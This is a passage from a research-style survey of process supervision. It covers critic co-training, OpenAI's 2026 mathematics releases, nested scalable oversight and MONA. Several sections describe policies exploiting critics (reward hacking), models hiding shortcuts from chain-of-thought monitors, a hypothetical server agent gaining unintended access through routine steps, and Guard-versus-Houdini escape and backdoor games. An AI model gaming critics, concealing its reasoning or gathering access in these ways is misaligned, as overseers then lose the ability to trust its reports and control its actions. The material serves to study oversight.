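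Hong and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy only on a fixed benchmark, where it stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout training. The policy exploited the frozen critic even though that critic scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, so the benchmark evidently didn't capture an important difference between the two critics. The critic's miss rate on the policy's current errors must have differed greatly between the two runs, but the study doesn't report it.

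Two other systems from 2025 update a critic that judges steps. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), Cui, Yuan and colleagues train a process reward model (PRM) during reinforcement learning, using only whether each final answer was right. When they tested the critic on the policy's own new solutions, a frozen PRM's accuracy started high and fell during training, while the updated PRM's accuracy rose. This is direct evidence that co-training helps a critic keep pace, although accuracy here means agreement with the final answer, not with expert step labels.

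In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues train a critic that writes a judgment of each step, and reward it when its overall verdict matches the known answer. The critic did well for its size on ProcessBench, so a model can learn to locate faulty steps without step labels. But ProcessBench is a fixed collection of other models' solutions, so this result can't show whether the critic kept pace with the policy it was trained alongside.

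### Co-training without known answers

Known answers make co-training much easier because they expose many of the critic's mistakes. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried co-training without them in *CoVerRL*. They built on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many solutions to a problem and treats the most common answer as correct. In CoVerRL, the model that generates the solutions also acts as critic. It checks up to eight solutions that reach the majority answer, and the problem stays in the training set only if most of them pass. The critic then trains to accept the majority answer and reject the least common one.

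Pan and colleagues used the true answers to measure how well this worked, but not for training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the critic went from catching about 22% of the wrong majority answers to catching nearly 50% as the policy improved. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the right ones throughout. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often a critic catches the current policy's own errors.

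The accepted-error rate also fell: about 25% of the majority answers that the model trained on were wrong at the start, compared with 12% at the end. According to the accepted-error formula, the final rate would have been about 18% if the critic had still caught only 22% of errors. This suggests that roughly half of the improvement came from the policy making fewer errors and half from the critic catching more of them.

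With the critic frozen, the policy averaged 33.4% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the full method and 33.1% for ordinary TTRL. A frozen critic was hardly better than none. The researchers didn't report its catch rate, so it's unclear whether the critic got worse or stayed poor. Much of the gain probably came from learning how to check at all, since the model started with no training in checking. That gain is available only once, so a critic that starts out well trained might not improve in the same way.

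*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026; again a different Li) reports both sides of the comparison. Its system, TTRL-CoCoV, also uses one model as both policy and critic, but the critic judges only the proposed answer, not the steps that led to it. It does this by substituting the answer back into the problem. When at least 60% of samples agree, the critic trains on the majority answer. When fewer than 40% agree, the critic chooses among the leading answers. In between, the system skips the critic because its judgment there was no better than a majority vote.

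The verification error rate rose above 35% during training with a frozen critic but fell steadily with an updated one. On AIME 2025, the policy trained with the updated critic solved 18.2% of problems per attempt, compared with 9.8% with the frozen critic. This supports the idea that a frozen critic gets worse at judging the policy's new work. But the error rate combines missed errors with false alarms, so the miss rate alone could have followed a different trend. And because the policy and critic share parameters, training the policy alone may have damaged the model's ability to check, so the critic's decline could come from forgetting rather than from errors that are harder to detect.

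Li and colleagues also penalized the critic more heavily for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. This lowered what they call the false positive ratio to about 0.6. If that is the miss rate, the improved critic still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### A policy rewarded for fooling the critic

In ordinary co-training, the critic sees new errors only when the policy happens to make them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a policy to look for errors that the critic misses. Their "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the critic accepts, and their "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepts. The critic, a much smaller model, trains on both provers' solutions, with labels from known answers. The wrong solutions that the sneaky prover finds in one round are then used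 to train the critic in the next.

Over several rounds on school mathematics problems, the critic became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so training a critic to resist a strong policy did not protect human readers from the same policy.

This game differs from the other systems in having a real capability gap, as the following table shows.

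| System | Critic compared with the policy | Labels for new errors | What the researchers measured about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Each starts from the other | Experts, then repeated checks | Score accuracy and analysis quality on held-out proofs |
| PRIME | Starts from the same model | Known answers | Accuracy on the policy's new solutions |
| RL Tango | Similar size | Known answers | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark |
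| Cooper | Similar size | Known answers, altered solutions | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark |
| CoVerRL | Same model | Majority answers | Catch rate on the policy's current errors |
| TTRL-CoCoV | Same model | Majority answers | Combined error rate during training |
| Prover–verifier game | Much smaller | Known answers | Resistance to the sneaky prover |

The game shows that a smaller critic can improve against a stronger policy when the correct labels come from another source. On problems that only the policy can solve, nobody could be certain which prover's solutions were wrong.

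### How co-training breaks down

Consensus fails when most samples contain the same error, which Pan and colleagues call the consensus trap. Under ordinary TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer stayed wrong on about 30% of problems. Rewarding the majority answer had made the samples more alike, so fewer differing solutions remained to reveal a wrong majority. Discarding problems with low agreement helped only at first, because agreement soon rose on wrong answers too.

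A critic can escape the trap only if it rejects an answer that most of the policy's samples support, but some reward formulas penalize it for doing so. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both solutions to scientific questions and strategies for checking them, and a fixed outside model carries out the checks. In the first stage, known answers are available for 1% to 10% of the questions. A strategy that accepts every right solution receives a reward equal to the share of wrong solutions it rejects. If it rejects even one right solution, that share becomes a penalty.

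The second stage has no known answers, so solutions that pass at least about 80% of the checks are treated as correct. Suppose nine out of ten strategies miss the same error. The tenth, which correctly rejects the solution, gets a negative score on this part of the reward, while a strategy that accepts everything gets zero. He and colleagues recognise that strategies could agree closely without telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they add a reward for diverse strategies. They also reward strategies for being close to the average one, to discourage irrelevant checks, though this could also discourage an unusual but valuable check. The early training on known answers gives the loop a better start, but it can't correct an error that first appears later.

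A critic can also collapse into giving the same verdict on everything. When Pan and colleagues combined TTRL with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, the critic ended up rejecting nearly all solutions, right or wrong. Its catch rate was close to 100%, but the policy's accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. The solutions that reached the majority answer were fairly similar, while the wrong ones varied widely, and the critic learned much more about rejecting than about accepting. CoVerRL avoided this by training on equal numbers of both kinds of solution and changing the training algorithm.

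Kong and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Adding difficult, error-prone proofs to their critic's training data raised its catch rate from 72% to 80% but lowered its acceptance of valid proofs from 66% to 57%. Adding repaired versions of flawed proofs raised acceptance to 81% but lowered the catch rate by 3 points. A critic that trains mainly on the errors it used to miss therefore also needs correct work that is just as hard to judge.

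Updating the critic also means that the same proof can earn different rewards in different rounds, so the reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving. In *Cooper*, the reward stayed flat while accuracy rose. A critic that trains only on the newest errors may also stop catching older ones, and the policy can then start making them again. Keeping old errors in the training data should help. To tell whether the critic is keeping pace, a developer needs fresh, independently labelled samples of the policy's work from every round, because neither the reward nor a fixed benchmark can show this.

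## How far can process supervision be relied on for superhuman reasoners?

When a policy solves problems that nobody else can solve, its developer has no known answers to check the policy's answers against. Advocates of process supervision hope that people can still check the steps. In 2022, early advocates argued that it makes models useful where nobody can score the outcome, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. They also argued that it should be safer in the long run, because a powerful system trained on outcomes may learn to game the way those outcomes are measured.

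For process supervision to stay safe as policies improve, four premises have to hold:

1. The steps that the policy writes are the reasoning behind its answer.
2. The overseer, whether a person, a critic or a program, can judge each step.
3. If every step is sound, the whole is sound.
4. The overseer's judgments stay accurate while the policy trains against them.

If they all hold, a more capable policy is no harder to supervise than a weak one. It may take more steps, or choose them better, but the overseer can still judge each step. Mathematics is the most favourable case, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies published enough new mathematics to test it.

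### Submitted proofs and private reasoning

The first premise hardly matters for a proof. If each line follows from the lines before it, the theorem is true, even if the policy guessed the result and made up the argument afterwards. A critic grading a proof can therefore ignore how the policy found it.

Private reasoning, or the chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Developers read it to find out what the policy is doing, for example whether it plans to solve a puzzle or to alter the file that tests the answer. This requires the text to accurately reflect what the policy is doing, and grading the text can make it less accurate. If a critic lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the policy can recover the reward either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Research on training pressure has found that models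 can learn to continue the behaviour without mentioning it. As of September 2026, OpenAI keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning to keep it useful for monitoring.

A developer can still reward the steps of submitted work, such as the finished proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2's critic scored. A PRM that scores a reasoning model's private reasoning, as in the experiments by Dontsov and colleagues, would put pressure on that reasoning if a developer used it for training. Showing the critic only submitted work probably doesn't fully shield the private reasoning, because the same network writes both and training on one can change the other.

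Outside mathematics, a critic also learns less from sound submitted steps. A policy asked to choose among three suppliers might be able to write a reasonable case for any of them, so a critic could correctly approve every line without learning why the policy chose that supplier.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

For the second premise, mathematics has an unusually good overseer, the formal proof checker. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) was released with both a written proof and a version in Lean, a formal language with its own checker. The theorem states that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

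But the Lean version is not a translation of the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found several mismatches. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

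In an example from the same study, the researchers wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and now has a valid proof, but the original proof is still wrong. This matters for process supervision because critics make a similar mistake when they fill in a missing argument themselves and then approve the proof, as Naik and colleagues observed.

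If a developer rewarded written proofs whenever a Lean translation passed, the faulty factorization would earn full reward, just as a lucky final answer does under outcome supervision. Such a check is an excellent test of the theorem, but it doesn't test the written steps unless the policy submits the Lean proof itself as its work, and people often find Lean proofs hard to learn from.

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what it should. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) shows that experts get this wrong fairly often. It covers 50 theorems that people had formalised and reviewed by hand, and AI audits later found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements has had 511 such corrections. However, reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof, and in this case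 AI checkers caught errors that human reviewers had missed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. At release, 127 of the solved problems had machine-checked proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalized by late November. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

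OpenAI found faults in some of the manuscripts within a day. It withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found these problems. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with faults could be much higher, since these were one day's findings and most of the manuscripts had no outside review.

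*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a far higher rate of errors. Liu's group develops OSVerify, a checker in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. However, Liu's group is reporting on its own tool, and 11 preprints are a small share of the release. A theorem can also be true even if its proof contains a mistake, since the proof may be repairable. If most of the mistakes in the release leave the theorem true, a filter that only has to keep out false theorems could have a low accepted-error rate, even though a critic that approved the same manuscripts step by step would be missing many errors.

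Liu gives another case that fits the earlier distinction between a poorly directed check and a missing ability. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number theory draft for 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. This is a single error, picked to show the tool's strengths, but it shows that a weaker model working differently can find a fault that strong models missed in 12 rounds of review.

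The faults a checker reports also need checking. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a fuller textbook version and objected to a missing case that the statement did not require.

### How long people needed

How quickly people could check the new results depended mostly on the form of the evidence. Liu describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. It is an explicit formula for a map with two properties that could not occur together if the conjecture were true. Checking the formula takes some algebra, regardless of how hard it was to find, whereas long proofs took much longer to check.

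| Result | What there is to check | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, July | An explicit formula | Verified by a proof assistant within a day |
| Complex structure on the six-sphere, August | 108 pages, later a Lean proof | Experts found it plausible but were still examining it in November |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 166 pages and a Lean proof | Lean version done in 17 hours; mathematicians still studying the text two months later |
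| Yang–Mills theory exists, October | 1,147 unpublished pages | Withheld until a committee of five physicists is convinced |

Readability is part of the difficulty. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but could learn very little from it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's October report. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

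An expert who can't follow a step can reject it, which is safe but throws away correct work. They can also ask for a longer explanation, which a policy could be trained to provide. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody has yet published expert marks on a random sample of the release, which would settle the accepted-error rate.

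### Harder problems raise the error rate

A stronger policy makes fewer errors on the same problems, and in earlier sections this often outweighed the critic's higher miss rate. But people give stronger policies harder problems. They gave this policy 4,000 open questions, and it produced publishable results on roughly a tenth of them. In February 2026, by Liu's count, experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions to First Proof, a set of ten research lemmas, to be correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

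The table applies the accepted-error formula to problems of different difficulty. The numbers are illustrative, and the critic accepts 90% of correct work throughout.

| Share of submitted proofs that are wrong | Accepted-error rate, critic misses 1% | Accepted-error rate, critic misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 33.3% |

More errors get through in the bottom row, where a third of the accepted work is wrong, even though the critic is the same and misses the same share of errors. That row may be too pessimistic for OpenAI's release, because a policy can also report that it failed, and OpenAI hasn't published its unsuccessful attempts. A formal proof checker given a correct statement avoids the problem, because its miss rate is practically zero.

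### Overseeing a stronger model in stages

If a critic is too weak to judge a policy directly, a chain of intermediate models might help. The developer uses a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and tries to calculate how often it succeeds.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The Guard wins with probability

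1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, for which they use its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. In their model, general ability makes no difference until a model can play the game at all. After that, skill rises in a straight line until further ability stops helping.

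The nested version succeeds only if the Guard wins at every stage. For example, suppose the Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, both skills rise one point per point of general ability, and the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard.

| Stages | Chance that the Guard wins each stage | Chance that it wins them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
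| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two stages are better than one because each Guard faces an easier opponent, but with four stages the extra chances to fail outweigh this benefit. If the game favours the Houdini when both players are equally capable, a single stage tends to be best, though even then it is unlikely to succeed.

Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two arguments. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages, the estimated success rates are:

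| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight, even though debate looks like the exception, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These percentages are poor estimates of a step-level critic's miss rate. The Guards judged whole programs, debates or conversations, and neither side trained against the other. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, whereas most errors in a proof are unintentional. The researchers also ran only single-stage games and calculated the nested results from the fitted lines, treating the stages as independent. If all the models in a chain share a blind spot, an error that gets past one will probably get past the next.

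The comparison of slopes transfers better than the success rates. Oversight gets easier as models become more capable if checking improves faster than evasion, as it did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, evasion improved faster. More capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but their backdoors were no harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger policies make ordinary mathematical errors that are harder to catch. The results may differ because the planted backdoors were so simple that people could often see them at once.

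### Sound steps and an unsound whole

The third premise is true by definition in a formal proof, but in ordinary work it depends on what the overseer counts as part of the work. The sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Even if those two had no mistakes of their own, their conclusions would have lacked a proof, and a critic that judges each step by whether it follows from what came before would have been right to approve every step in them. When hundreds of manuscripts cite one another, a single missed error can spread, so the critic needs to follow these dependencies.

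Small doubts can also add up over a long argument, and in an obfuscated argument nobody can find the step where the fault lies.

Sequences of actions are even harder to supervise, because a step's effect depends on what the policy does later. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. It asks for read access to a log, copies a configuration file and schedules a job for the weekend. Each step is routine, but together they might give the agent access that nobody meant to grant. An overseer who only checks whether each step is reasonable would approve them all. To catch the problem, the overseer has to consider what each step makes possible. Training also must not reward the agent for a combination that the overseer didn't foresee.

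### Rewarding only what the overseer approves

Farquhar and colleagues propose such a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow later, so a step that looks pointless now can become common if it leads to a high score ten steps on. In MONA, each step earns only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

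where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards never flow back to it. The policy can still take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

Suppose a policy first writes the tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training reinforces very weak tests because they make the later reward easy to earn. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends on the overseer's judgment of the tests, not on how easily the program passes them later. The policy therefore gains nothing from a multi-step plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

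This strengthens the fourth premise, but a good critic is still necessary. Farquhar and colleagues say the method trades multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which they consider easier to address. A convincing but invalid lemma is a single-step problem, because the policy earns the reward as soon as the critic approves it. Blind-spot concentration could therefore rise under MONA exactly as the reweighting formula predicts.

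The method also limits how far the policy can surpass its overseer. If a strange-looking lemma becomes useful only thirty pages later, and the overseer can't foresee its use, the policy has no incentive to write it. The developer can let the overseer inspect the finished proof and approve the lemma in hindsight, but then later success influences the reward again, which removes some of the protection.

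A PRM doesn't automatically provide this protection. If each step's score trains only that step, training resembles MONA with a learned overseer. If each step is also trained on the scores of later steps, the policy can still write an early step that helps later ones score highly. Either way, a fixed PRM has the weaknesses that Tiwari and colleagues exposed when their policy earned full reward for a single empty sentence.

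### What different uses ask of the critic

Filtering, training and certification rely on the four premises to different degrees.

| Use | What the critic has to do | Independent evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering finished work | Reject most of the wrong work on the problems in use | Expert marks on a random sample of accepted work |
| Giving a training signal | Rank better work above worse, even as the policy adapts | Fresh marks from every round, including the highest-scoring work |
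| Certifying safety | Miss almost nothing, even from a policy that searches for misses | Attacks by strong models, and tests that don't rely on the policy's text |

Filtering relies least on the critic, because the policy doesn't learn from the critic's mistakes and the user can add a second check. A critic with a large blind spot may still be worth using if it lowers the accepted-error rate. To measure that rate, experts have to mark a random sample of accepted work from the problems people use the policy for. If they marked such a sample of 300 manuscripts and found no false result, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted manuscripts contain one. A sample of easier problems would not support this conclusion, for the reason given in the table of error rates above.

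A training signal has to stay accurate as the policy optimizes against it, because if the critic consistently misjudges one kind of step, the policy will learn to produce more of them. As with co-training, the developer needs newly marked work from each round. This should include the work that the critic scores highest, since exploits are concentrated there. A second critic that isn't used in the reward, preferably from another model family, can give an early warning, although it may have the same blind spot. Keeping the policy's private reasoning out of the reward also helps preserve that reasoning as evidence.

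Certifying that a policy is safe means making a claim about what it won't do, even on tasks nobody has tried. That claim depends on the critic's worst-case miss rate, not its average. The developer would have to let strong models search for harmful or wrong work that the critic misses, and would want evidence that doesn't rely on the policy's own account, such as records of its actions and controlled tests of its behaviour.

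Engels and colleagues mention that American aviation standards require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that accepted steps meet a similar standard, with fewer than one in 100,000 wrong, experts would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no errors. This would take roughly 80,000 hours at the pace of *Hard2Verify*, where experts marked fewer than four steps an hour. The result would apply only to one version of the policy, one mix of problems, and steps the experts could judge.
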